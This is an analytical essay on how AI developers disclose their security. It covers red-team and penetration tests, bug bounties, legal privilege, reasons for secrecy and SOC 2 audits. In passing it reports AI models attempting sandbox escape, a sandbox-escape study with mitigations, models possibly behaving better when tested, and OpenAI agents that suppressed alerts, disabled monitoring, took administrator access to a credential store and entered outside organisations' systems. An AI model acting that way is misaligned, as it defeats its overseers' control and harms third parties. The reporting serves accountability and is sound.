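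That explanation is hard to believe for frontier weights. Anthropic, which has done more than many companies to protect its weights, says it would need further investment to stop the most capable states from stealing them. A rival that spent almost nothing would more likely have neglected the problem or given up on it, and its customers would want to know either way. The inference is weaker for research secrets, because they are partly in people's heads and a company might sensibly decide that its ability to protect them is limited.

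To be useful, the figure would have to include contractors and any security the company buys with its cloud services, and be defined the same way every year. A sharp fall while the company's models were becoming more capable would then be a warning sign, or at least something for the company to explain.

Developers could inflate the share of staff they report as working on security by relabelling ordinary engineers, and they would be tempted to if customers treated a bigger budget as better. High figures would then be even less trustworthy, but a low figure would be more credible, because a company that counted generously and still reported only 1% of its staff would probably have very few people working on security.

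## What red-team and penetration-test results show

A large security budget can buy weak protection, so a customer would learn more from the results of skilled people's attempts to break in than from the size of the budget. Developers commission such attempts and say so publicly. They also publish many red-teaming numbers, but nearly all of these describe how a model behaves rather than how well the company's own systems resist theft.

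### Four kinds of test

People use "red-teaming" to mean penetration tests, security red teams and tests of model behaviour, and sometimes bug bounties, in which a company offers to pay anyone who follows its rules and reports a flaw in its systems.

Penetration testers usually list as many flaws as they can find. A security red team needs only one working route and tries to stay hidden, so it also tests whether the defenders notice it.

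*Security on the Path to AGI* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that SpecterOps, a security firm, was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. This is the right kind of test for judging whether somebody could steal a model. The announcement states that the attacks help OpenAI find weaknesses and improve detection, but it doesn't report how many succeeded, what the attackers reached or how long they went unnoticed.

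Developers publish far more about their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a long document released with the model in September, covers the model's hacking ability, its answers to harmful requests and its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar balance. Its appendix on internal monitoring contains about three pages on how well automated monitors catch misbehaving models and less than one on the security of the weights.

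Some of this imbalance is reasonable. A developer can run a behaviour test thousands of times with little effort, and customers use the model directly. Details of a network's weak points might also help attackers. But readers can easily mistake pages of behaviour test results for a measurement of the company's security.

### An escape rate of 1.5%

In 1.5% of runs, for example, Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment when it could not otherwise complete the task. This figure measures only how often the model tries to break out, not how secure the environment is.

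Whether the model gets out also depends on the environment:

P(escape) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

In 100,000 such runs, Opus 5.5 would make about 1,500 attempts. Of these, 15 would succeed if the environment stopped 99%, and 750 would succeed if it stopped half. Anthropic's 1.5% figure would be accurate in either case. The figure also does not show whether anyone would notice an escape, and it has no bearing on a human thief who logs in with a stolen password and never interacts with the model.

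The rate varies greatly with the design of the test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes, which are environments meant to limit the files and networks a model can reach. They deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 put the rate of attempts to get round restrictions during the company's internal use at under 0.01%. The two figures cover different models and slightly different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the models. Even so, a critic could accurately cite a rate at least two thousand times as high as the one a spokesperson cites.

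Simple changes to how the company deploys a model can also reduce how often it reaches outside its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report holes, and having an automatic check review its actions before they ran. Such measures cut the rate by up to 96%, which would turn a rate of one third into little more than 1%. Anthropic now runs the test on new models before releasing them. Because the researchers weakened the sandboxes on purpose, the results don't show how strong Anthropic's real ones are.

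Some published tests leave out the company's defences. Anthropic, for example, tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. This is a sensible way to study the model, and it probably makes the results look worse than what customers experience, but nobody can use those results to judge the safeguards.

The same system card states, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. To interpret this statement, a reader would need to know how hard people had looked and what counts as critical. The same is true of reports on company networks, which use very similar wording.

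### What a security test result depends on

Suppose a developer has a well-built public website, but anyone with an employee's account can reach the model weights through a forgotten server. Two teams test the company in the same year, and neither makes a mistake.

| | Spring test | Autumn test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The website and the interface customers use | Every system, and the staff |
| Time | One week | Three months |
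| Starting access | None | An ordinary employee's laptop and account |
| Testers | Two consultants with a standard checklist | Six specialists who have broken into similar companies |
| Defenders | Know the dates | Do not know about the test |
| Result | "No critical findings" | "Full compromise" |

Both results are accurate. The spring team did not test the forgotten server because it was out of scope. Customers would think the company was secure if it published only the spring result, and that anyone could break in if somebody leaked only the autumn one.

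The scope of a test matters most when it excludes the easiest way in. Companies often have good reasons for exclusions, since a test could crash a service that customers depend on, and bribing a real employee would be unkind and possibly illegal. But a test that rules out tricking or bribing staff barely measures the risk from insiders.

The effect of time is easy to underestimate. Suppose a team needs 30 working days on average to find a route to the weights, with the same chance of success each day. Its chance of finding nothing in t days is then about e^(−t/30). After a five-day test that is 85%, and after 60 days it is 14%. A clean result from a one-week test is therefore what one should expect even if the route exists. (Real testers learn as they go, so their chances probably improve, which makes a short test look even worse.)

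The result of a test depends on the access the testers start with. Suppose they have a 20% chance of getting into an employee's account and, from there, a 50% chance of reaching the model's weights. They will reach the weights 10% of the time if they start outside, and 50% of the time if they start with an account. It would be unfair to the company to report the 50% as the chance that a stranger could steal its model. Starting inside is still realistic, because foreign operatives do take jobs at technology companies, and it keeps the testers from spending their whole budget on getting in.

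Warning the defenders about a test can skew the result either way. Staff who know the dates may watch their screens more closely and block the testers within minutes. Or they may recognise the testers and leave them alone so that the test can cover more ground. Either way, the company doesn't learn whether its staff would catch a real intruder without warning. Behaviour tests have a similar problem, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that the company's models may do this more often than the company believes.

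Testers commonly rate each flaw separately, but an attacker can combine several moderate flaws into a serious attack. Even if a report lists six moderate findings and no critical ones, a skilled attacker might be able to steal the company's best model quickly.

### Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI

Public results from a real developer's network are rare, but Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security firm, provided one in September 2026. They had spent some months looking for flaws at frontier developers. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they combined a flaw in another company's software with one in OpenAI's own systems. They started at OpenAI's public help forum, which is separate from the staff forum that a hacker entered in 2023. From there they gained access to the ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) accounts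 of people who had logged in to the forum. Some of those people worked for OpenAI, and the researchers used an employee's account to reach an internal code repository.

To prove they had got in, they submitted a harmless proposed change to the code. They went no further and deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed its part about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

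The public learned of the intrusion from the researchers, who described it on their company's blog on 13 September. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes their claim that they went from "initial discovery" to the repository in under 72 hours. Press accounts differ on how many employees' accounts were involved. Bradbury describes access to one, while The Hacker News reports that the researchers took over several. Both could be right if the researchers took over several but needed only one to reach the code.

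This is much better evidence than a statement that experts regularly test OpenAI's security, because it identifies the attackers, what they reached and roughly how long they took. Three people working for three days is less effort than RAND assumed for its SL2 attacker, one capable professional with several weeks. However, the 72 hours probably understates how long the attack took. The attackers had first found one of the flaws with an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, but could not turn it into a reliable attack. They did that overnight once Anthropic released Opus 5 in July.

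An honest tester using the older model would have reported that the flaw was hard to exploit. A few weeks or months later that report would have been wrong, because testers had better tools, even though the software had not changed. Any result that depends on the testers' skill now goes out of date whenever a better model comes out, which happens several times a year.

The intrusion is mainly evidence about the security of research secrets, which companies often keep in code. It does not show that anyone could have copied OpenAI's model weights. Even for research secrets the evidence is incomplete, because the researchers did not check how much they could have taken. They stopped at a harmless change, which a thief would not have done, so the result shows only that an attacker could get at least that far.

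It also makes OpenAI's own testing less reassuring. The company had announced continuous red-teaming by SpecterOps more than a year before, and outsiders still found a way in. This shows that having a testing programme guarantees little. It isn't evidence that SpecterOps did poor work, because the flaw may have been new and no red team finds everything.

The repair in 14 hours is a good sign, but it measures only how fast OpenAI fixes a flaw after somebody explains it. A customer worried about theft would rather know how long OpenAI would take to notice an intruder on its own.

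### Bounty totals

Hacktron's payment came from OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and such programmes produce public numbers. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that hundreds of people signed up when OpenAI launched its programme and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. That count could equally be the result of very insecure software or of hundreds of people starting to look on the same day.

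The number of flaws reported to a company depends heavily on how much it pays for reports. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026, it raised typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average, and the best reports can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI also plans a security sprint in which outside researchers will work with AI, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). These changes will probably increase the number of reported flaws, but the increase would not show that OpenAI had become less secure.

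Outsiders can infer a little from the size of the reward about which attackers the programme imitates. Few people would spend $1 million of their own money for a chance at $172,000. RAND's SL3 attacker may have $1 million and the SL4 attacker $10 million, so a year in which nobody claims the top reward is some evidence that cheap attacks would fail, but hardly any that expensive ones would. Payments can also be a poor measure of severity. Hacktron's $6,500 was a small fraction of the maximum and covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side, but the two flaws together gave access to an internal code repository.

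Some bounties cover model behaviour rather than the company's defences. When OpenAI launched its first programme in 2023, it asked people to report problems with model behaviour elsewhere, because these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). OpenAI (2026) has since opened a separate bounty for misuse and safety problems. It still excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs private campaigns on some types, such as those involving biological risks, for researchers who apply. A combined total for the two programmes would mix flaws in the company's security with problems in how its models behave.

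The safety bounty's total also depends on its rules. A prompt injection that hijacks somebody's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Some threshold makes sense, because OpenAI needs to be able to reproduce a problem. But the total would leave out an attack that works 30% of the time, even though such an attack has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

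### Terms of silence

Bounty hunters usually cannot publish their findings whenever they like. A company typically promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules, which typically require them to keep a flaw confidential until the company agrees to its release. Anyone who publishes early may lose the payment and the legal protection. OpenAI's 2023 policy for people reporting flaws followed this pattern, and its security team aimed to authorise release within 90 days.

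A period of silence protects users while the company repairs the flaw, and it can be short. Hacktron could not have completed its attack before Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, so it published within about seven weeks of completing it. But if a company can indefinitely withhold permission to publish, or forbids publication altogether, as some private programmes do, it can let researchers describe the flaws it fixed quickly and keep the embarrassing ones secret. Outsiders also never hear from bug hunters who tried for weeks and failed, though those failures would be evidence of good security.

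OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says that in certain circumstances it may share a flaw with public agencies or the public without the vendor's consent. This is reasonable because a vendor that ignores a report leaves its users exposed, and the same reasoning applies to flaws in OpenAI's products.

### Summary letters

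After a penetration test, the testing firm typically writes a full report for the company, listing every flaw it found and how to reproduce it. It may also write a summary letter of a page or two for the company's customers. The letter typically lists the firm, the dates and the system tested, and summarizes the findings in general terms. Companies tend to give it to business customers on request, often under a confidentiality agreement, so a customer who reads it may not be allowed to share its contents.

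A summary letter is useful because it confirms that a named firm did the test, and a good letter also gives the number of flaws at each level of severity. But the test usually covers the product the customer is buying, because that is where the customer's data goes. It may not cover the research network that holds an unreleased model.

The wording can also be true but leave out important details. "No critical findings remain open" may mean that the testers found none, or that they found nine and the company fixed them before the firm wrote the letter. A company that fixed nine is not necessarily worse than one that had none, since it looked hard and acted on what it found, but a customer would want to know which is the case.

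### What a useful result would state

A short public statement could answer most of these questions and show readers what the conclusions are based on. METR's (2026) summary of a test of Opus 5.5 is an example, although the test concerned whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether anyone could steal it. The evaluators state which two claims they examined, that they had ten business days of access, and that they used five tasks to test the model's abilities. They also say that Anthropic did not pay them and could review and edit the text before they approved it. They list what they did not assess, including whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

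A security version for a fictional developer might read as follows:

> From March to May, six testers from an outside firm tried to copy the weights of our most capable model. They started with an ordinary engineer's account. We did not let them bribe staff or enter buildings, and our security team did not know about the test. On day 31 they reached the system that grants access to the weights. Our staff noticed them on day 38, before they had copied anything. We closed the route, and a second attempt in July failed to reach that system.

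This disclosure contains no technique and names no software, but it would let a customer compare the attackers with RAND's levels and see that an intruder spent a week in a very sensitive place before anybody noticed. The company should also disclose who paid the testers and whether it edited their conclusions.

To rule out selective publication, a developer would have to commit to publishing a test's result before the test began, or publish the results of all its tests over a given period. Otherwise, a developer that commissions five independent tests, each with a 50% chance of coming back clean, has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it can publish while withholding the others.

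Even a complete set of clean results would leave a lot of doubt, because there would be so few of them. By the 95% standard used earlier for clean years, if three independent teams fail to reach the weights, the next such team could still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding. How each test went is more informative than whether the team succeeded. It is far more reassuring if three teams each got stuck in the first week and were caught within hours than if all three ran out of time one step from the weights, but a company could report either outcome as three clean tests.

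## The reasons for withholding results

Customers rarely see a statement like the fictional one above, even though a developer could write one in an afternoon. A developer might withhold its results because they could help attackers, expose somebody's secrets, or lead to lawsuits and lost sales. The police or a contract might forbid publication. Staff might also stop reporting problems if their reports became public.

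Some of these reasons justify more secrecy than others. A company may have good reason to hide how an intruder got in, but no good reason to hide a yearly count, such as "We confirmed four intrusions last year, one of which reached research code. We also commissioned three attempts to steal our weights, and one succeeded."

### Helping attackers

If a security red team reaches the weights through a forgotten server and the company publishes the route before closing it, a thief who didn't already know about the server can use the same route. AI has also made early publication more dangerous, because it could help a thief complete a partial attack. Hacktron's researchers knew of a flaw they could not reliably exploit until a new Claude model helped them do it overnight.

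Most flaws stop being useful to attackers once somebody fixes them, so security researchers usually tell the company first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing. Deadlines like this may speed up repairs. Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, though other things changed too. An AI developer could handle its own test results the same way, but some weaknesses would need a longer deadline because replacing the hardware in a data centre can take years.

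A principle from 1883 also counts against secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. NIST followed this principle in the encryption contest that included DFC, publishing the candidates' designs and inviting people to attack them. A developer's defence is therefore badly designed if its weights would be in danger once people knew how it guarded them.

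But Kerckhoffs was writing about what a defence should rely on, and secrecy can still be useful as an extra. A cipher's key is short and its owner can change it in seconds, whereas a developer's network has thousands of settings, employees and suppliers, some of which will be weak at any given time. An attacker who doesn't know which ones are weak has to spend time looking, which gives the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

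Secrecy also keeps information from people who would help. Arnold and Llerena accept that published details can be dangerous, but they point out that once the basic facts about the Hugging Face break-in were public, outsiders, including some who worked for OpenAI's competitors, quickly asked many of the right questions.

A yearly count could help attackers choose a target, even though it wouldn't show them how to get in. If four developers reported that every attempt to steal their weights had failed and a fifth reported a successful theft, a foreign intelligence service would know to try the fifth first. A thief could also learn from the count whether anyone had noticed the theft. Someone who copied the weights in March and reads in January that the company confirmed no thefts knows that the way in is probably still open.

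A developer could reduce both problems by publishing a year late, leaving out cases still under investigation, and repeating any test that succeeded until it fails. A spy would still learn a little from a reported count of zero. That advantage seems small for an operation on which a state might spend $10 million, but it is the best security reason for withholding even a count.

### Trade secrets and customers' secrets

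A full report of a break-in may describe how a company trains its models, where it keeps copies of the weights and which projects it considers most valuable. Publishing a technique also ends its legal protection as a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny of developers, agree that many security details are legitimately confidential.

One proposed solution is to show the full evidence to a few independent experts and publish a summary or a redacted version. Companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. OpenAI let SpecterOps attack its production systems, so it evidently does not consider them too secret for any outsider to see. The value of an expert's summary depends on how freely the expert can write it, and companies and evaluators do disagree about what the public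 version should include.

Developers can also publish more about their own failures than one might expect. Some of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September happened during training, which is among developers' most secret work. OpenAI must have judged that it could describe them without revealing too much.

Customers' secrets are a stronger reason for silence, because they aren't the company's to give away. Even a customer's name may be confidential. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) discuss the American securities regulator's efforts to make Covington & Burling, a law firm that hackers had broken into, name the clients whose files the hackers had reached. The firm refused, and in 2023 a judge ordered it to name seven. By then the public knew that the hackers might have reached the files of nearly 300 publicly traded clients, but not who most of them were.

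A count therefore usually exposes neither kind of secret, unless the category is very small. If a developer had only one defence ministry as a customer, reporting "one defence ministry affected" would identify it, but the developer could include that case in a larger total.

### Lawsuits and lost sales

Bad results give customers a reason to leave and injured people a reason to sue. These risks to the developer are a poor argument for secrecy on their own, since a customer who leaves after reading an accurate report has made a better-informed choice.

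A developer has a stronger reason to withhold results when its competitors publish nothing. Suppose five developers are equally secure, and one of them searches hard, finds four intrusions and publishes them. Its customers may move to a competitor that has suffered just as many but found none. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They also warn that a law could make this worse if it requires companies to report only what their own risk assessments uncover, but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Companies would then have a reason to do the assessments badly or skip them.

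This problem justifies one company's reluctance to go first, but not opposition to a rule that applies to everyone. If all five developers had to search to the same standard and publish in the same form, the one that searched hardest would lose much less by doing so. The anonymised, combined reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would also protect companies that search hard, though customers could no longer compare the five developers.

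Investors' reactions suggest how tempting it is to hide an attack. Amir and colleagues measured share-price falls of 0.7% after prompt disclosure and 3.6% after exposure. On those figures, hiding an attack costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. The hidden attacks were probably more serious, so disclosing them promptly would have cost more than 0.7%, and the true break-even point is likely higher. A developer that finds a spy has quietly copied its weights may well think the chance of exposure is lower than that.

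### How lawyers and insurers shape investigations

Fear of lawsuits also affects whether a company produces a written account of a breach. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, including those with consultants a lawyer hires to help give it. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. After a breach, a company therefore often has a lawyer hire the investigators.

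The best evidence on what follows comes from *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in law, policy and computer security interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 people who investigate and repair breaches, 16 from the insurance industry and five others. They reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. They also drew up twelve general statements about the industry, invited practitioners to refute them in an online workshop, and then dropped one.

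Insurers influence an investigation from the first phone call. A company with cyber insurance calls a hotline, which a law firm usually runs, and the lawyer recommends investigators from a list the insurer has approved. Investigators on the list typically charge about 30% less than usual. Woods and colleagues suspected that this lowered quality, but practitioners replied that agreeing contracts in advance saves time in a crisis. Insurers then learn little about what went wrong. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims, because lawyers preferred to answer its questions aloud.

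*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the lawyers' advice more closely. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed for this part of the research always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, and explained that such a report would have to record every mistake. Another recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable.

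Many lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, anyone who sues after the next breach can use the list as strong evidence.

Court orders to hand over reports on security breaches seem to have made less information public, not more. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach, and another court made a similar order against the shop chain Rutter's in 2021. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than 25% afterwards.

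Tests done before a breach have even less legal protection, because they are usually ordinary business rather than legal advice. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 breach, a court refused to treat them as privileged. Some lawyers therefore try to soften such documents. One said assessments were often "toned down", and another had told a testing firm to leave a terrible report as a draft. Most of those interviewed still thought companies would keep commissioning tests, because preventing a breach matters more than avoiding an awkward document. But when a customer receives a reassuring summary letter after a penetration test, a lawyer may have edited the report behind it.

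The lawyers' choices also bias the written record in companies' favour. Several said they were more willing to request a report when the breached company had strong security, and less willing when its security was extremely poor. Even if a developer published every investigation report it had, its worst breaches might be missing.

A company that avoids writing down security findings can lose track of them. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that staff leave and take their knowledge with them, that technical teams struggle to get money for improvements nobody has recommended in writing, and that some advice, such as a list of 7,000 network addresses, is impossible to give aloud. Most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed.

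Interviews like these can show how a practice works, but not how common it is or how much damage it does. The researchers also did not interview companies' own chief lawyers, who may have much influence at a developer as large as OpenAI. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, so legal caution does not always prevent disclosure. But Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig in June 2026, still suggests hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

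Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep material from a breach investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return require companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis about what happened. The disclosure requirement is essential. With confidentiality alone, investigators could be franker with the company, but customers would find it harder to sue a negligent one and would learn nothing in exchange.

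### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit against OpenAI may show how a court would use a developer's disclosures. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

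*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each loss of control, 80 of them would bring fines of $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each misled user, a million of them would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

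The case gives lawyers reason to be cautious. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, Stanciuc reports. Bonta then announced the suit by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to produce such a count of incidents.

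But silence would not have protected OpenAI either, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and was investigating who was behind it. Bonta also faults OpenAI for its "lack of transparency", and part of the case rests on statements that allegedly made its testing sound safer than it was. A company that had published accurate results would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone. The suit therefore gives companies a stronger reason to avoid reassuring claims that the evidence does not support than to withhold the evidence.

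It has also made some facts public. According to Stanciuc, the complaint describes agents gaining administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores its passwords and keys. It also reveals that OpenAI had warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems, in some cases reaching employees' names, birth dates and addresses. "Dozens" is vague, but it gives the public important information without naming any victims.

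Lawsuits are still a slow and unreliable way to obtain such facts. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for information in September and, by the state's account, received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted documents. The complaint also gives only one side's version. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own staff found Hugging Face's credentials while investigating an alert. Discovery could show which version is right, but Woods and colleagues note that few breaches lead to lawsuits and many of those settle before discovery begins. A judge can also keep the documents confidential.

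The number 80 is also hard to interpret. It is far smaller than the tens of thousands of episodes that Axios reported, so "losing control" must be a much narrower category. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much narrower without knowing how the company defined it.

Litigation can thus force out facts about a past incident, as it has here, but it also encourages every developer's lawyers to avoid written records of the next one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The interviews suggest the second could be considerable, because lawyers changed their routine advice after only one or two court rulings.

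### Orders and promises to keep quiet

Sometimes a company wants to publish its results but someone else has a right to stop it. The police may want to watch an intruder without the intruder knowing. An intelligence service may warn a developer about a foreign operation on condition that the developer keeps the source secret, because revealing the source could endanger a person or end years of surveillance. In these cases secrecy can protect far more people than publication would.

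Such restrictions usually concern a particular case and rarely need to be permanent. Even when the details are very secret, it may be possible to publish a total. Since 2015, American law has let technology companies publish, in broad bands, how many national-security demands for user data they receive, although they often may not discuss an individual demand. A developer could likewise report "0 to 4 intrusions by suspected states". With so few cases, readers would learn little from this range, but more than if the developer reported nothing.

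Companies sometimes withhold results from law enforcement too. A commentary on JD Supra warns that they may hold back test reports and audits for fear that sharing them would end the documents' legal privilege and let people use them in a lawsuit. American courts disagree about whether it would. Congress has removed the risk for some kinds of sharing, including the reports that companies will have to make under CIRCIA.

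Contracts are a weaker excuse for withholding results than police orders because the company agreed to them. A cloud provider may forbid its customers to describe its defences, and a testing firm may not want its name on a public report. A developer that has signed such a contract should honour it, but can ask for different terms next time. A large customer like OpenAI or Anthropic has a good chance of getting them, since few suppliers would have much reason to object to a yearly count that did not mention them.

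### Staff who stop reporting

An engineer who clicks on a malicious link may be the only person who knows about it. If she expects newspapers to report her mistake, she may keep quiet, and the security team will lose its best chance of stopping the intruder early. Publishing results could therefore lower d, the share of breaches that anyone detects.

Aviation offers good evidence that the fear is real. In 1975 the American regulator set up a programme for people to report mistakes and near misses. It handed the programme to NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

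The same system shows that publication and honest reporting can coexist. NASA removes the names from many of the reports and puts them in a database that anyone can search. The pilots got the protection they needed from punishment and embarrassment, and the public can still see the results. Hiding who wrote a report is harder at a developer, where colleagues may easily guess which of 80 security staff it was, but a yearly count contains no individual accounts.

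Managers may be a bigger problem than staff. If a published count affects the share price or somebody's bonus, a manager may prefer to record an intrusion as "suspicious activity". An outside auditor could make this riskier, but not impossible, by checking a sample of the records. At OpenAI, the reported pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki came from executives.

Aviation also keeps learning from accidents partly separate from assigning blame. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions. American law bars people from using those conclusions as evidence in damages suits, although they can generally use the facts its investigators collect. Woods and colleagues suggest that governments could fund similar investigations of security failures, as the American government did with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

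### What "cannot" means for a yearly count

A company that says it cannot publish its results may mean that it does not know them, is not allowed to reveal them, or prefers not to.

| Reason | Kind of "cannot" | Covers technical detail? | Covers a yearly count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected the breach or recorded the cause | Does not know | Yes | Only for breaches nobody detected |
| Details would help attackers | Prefers not to say | Yes, until the company fixes the weakness | Slightly |
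| The company's trade secrets | Prefers not to say | Yes | No |
| Customers' secrets | May not say | Yes | Only if the number identifies a customer |
| Lawsuits and lost sales | Prefers not to say | Yes | Yes |
| Police or intelligence services | May not say | Yes, while the restriction lasts | Rarely |
| Contracts | May not say, by its own agreement | Often | Only if the contract covers totals |
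| Staff would report less | Prefers not to say | Names and identifying details | Slightly |

A developer that prefers not to publish its security results isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Withholding details of an unfixed weakness that could let someone steal its model's weights is responsible, even though no law forbids publishing those details. But the company can change its preference, and customers or legislators can give it reasons to.

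Of the reasons for withholding results, only the risk of lawsuits and lost sales applies almost fully to a yearly count, because a single number is what a plaintiff or competitor would quote. This reason also has the least to do with protecting the models. It would be much weaker if every developer had to publish the same count, and weaker still if the law limited how plaintiffs could use it.

A different remedy is needed when a company withholds a result because it does not know it. A company that does not know how many intruders it missed can still publish how many it found and how it looked for them. If it does not know why last year's breach happened because its lawyers advised against a written report, its ignorance resulted from a choice, and it can have a report written after the next breach.

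## What security certifications attest

A developer that publishes none of its test results can still pay an outside auditor to examine its controls and sign a statement about them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all do this, and business customers often ask for these statements before signing a contract. The statements are process evidence, and their value to someone worried about stolen model weights depends heavily on which systems the company chose to have audited.

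### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, in 2011 for cloud and technology companies, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. A SOC 2 report is an attestation, meaning an accountant's signed opinion on a company's statement about its own controls, though people often call it a certificate. Companies rarely publish the full report, but METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, published its own, *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which shows how the process works.

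The company first describes its system and sets its boundaries. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) allows a report to cover a whole company, one division, one function or a single type of information. METR chose the platform on which it tests AI models and left out its developers' sandboxes. It also left out the data centres, because Amazon runs them. The auditor assumed, without checking, that Amazon guards the buildings properly. METR relies on reading Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year.

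The company also chooses which of the five categories in the AICPA's title to include (METR chose only security) and writes down its controls. The criteria set general aims, such as restricting access to protected information, and the company decides how to meet them. The criteria do not mention model weights, but a developer could write controls specifically for weights.

An accountant then examines the controls. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on their design, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked in practice, as the compliance software company ZenGRC explains. METR's Type 1 report applies to a single date, 1 August 2025. The auditor concluded that METR's controls would meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively", which is a large assumption. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant tests that assumption by inspecting records and sampling cases over a period.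 The travel company ATPI (2025) has a Type 2 report that covers only three months, while OpenAI's latest covers a year.

If the accountant finds a failure during testing, they list it in the Type 2 report as an exception, and serious failures can lead to an unfavourable opinion. A report with no exceptions can still miss failures when the accountant checks only a sample. Suppose a company forgets to close the accounts of 2% of departing staff, and the accountant checks 25 departures. The chance of finding no forgotten account is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. If 500 people left that year, about ten of them could still log in. Some companies read too much into a report without exceptions. AliveCor, which makes portable heart monitors, tells customers that "zero exceptions listed" implies its platforms meet or exceed strict standards.

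The full report goes to a limited audience. A clause in METR's report limits its use to customers, partners, regulators and a few others, though METR put the report on its website. OpenAI gives its report to customers with an account on its portal, Anthropic provides documents on request, and xAI requires a signed confidentiality agreement. Google also has a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that companies can give to anyone but that leaves out the individual tests and their results.

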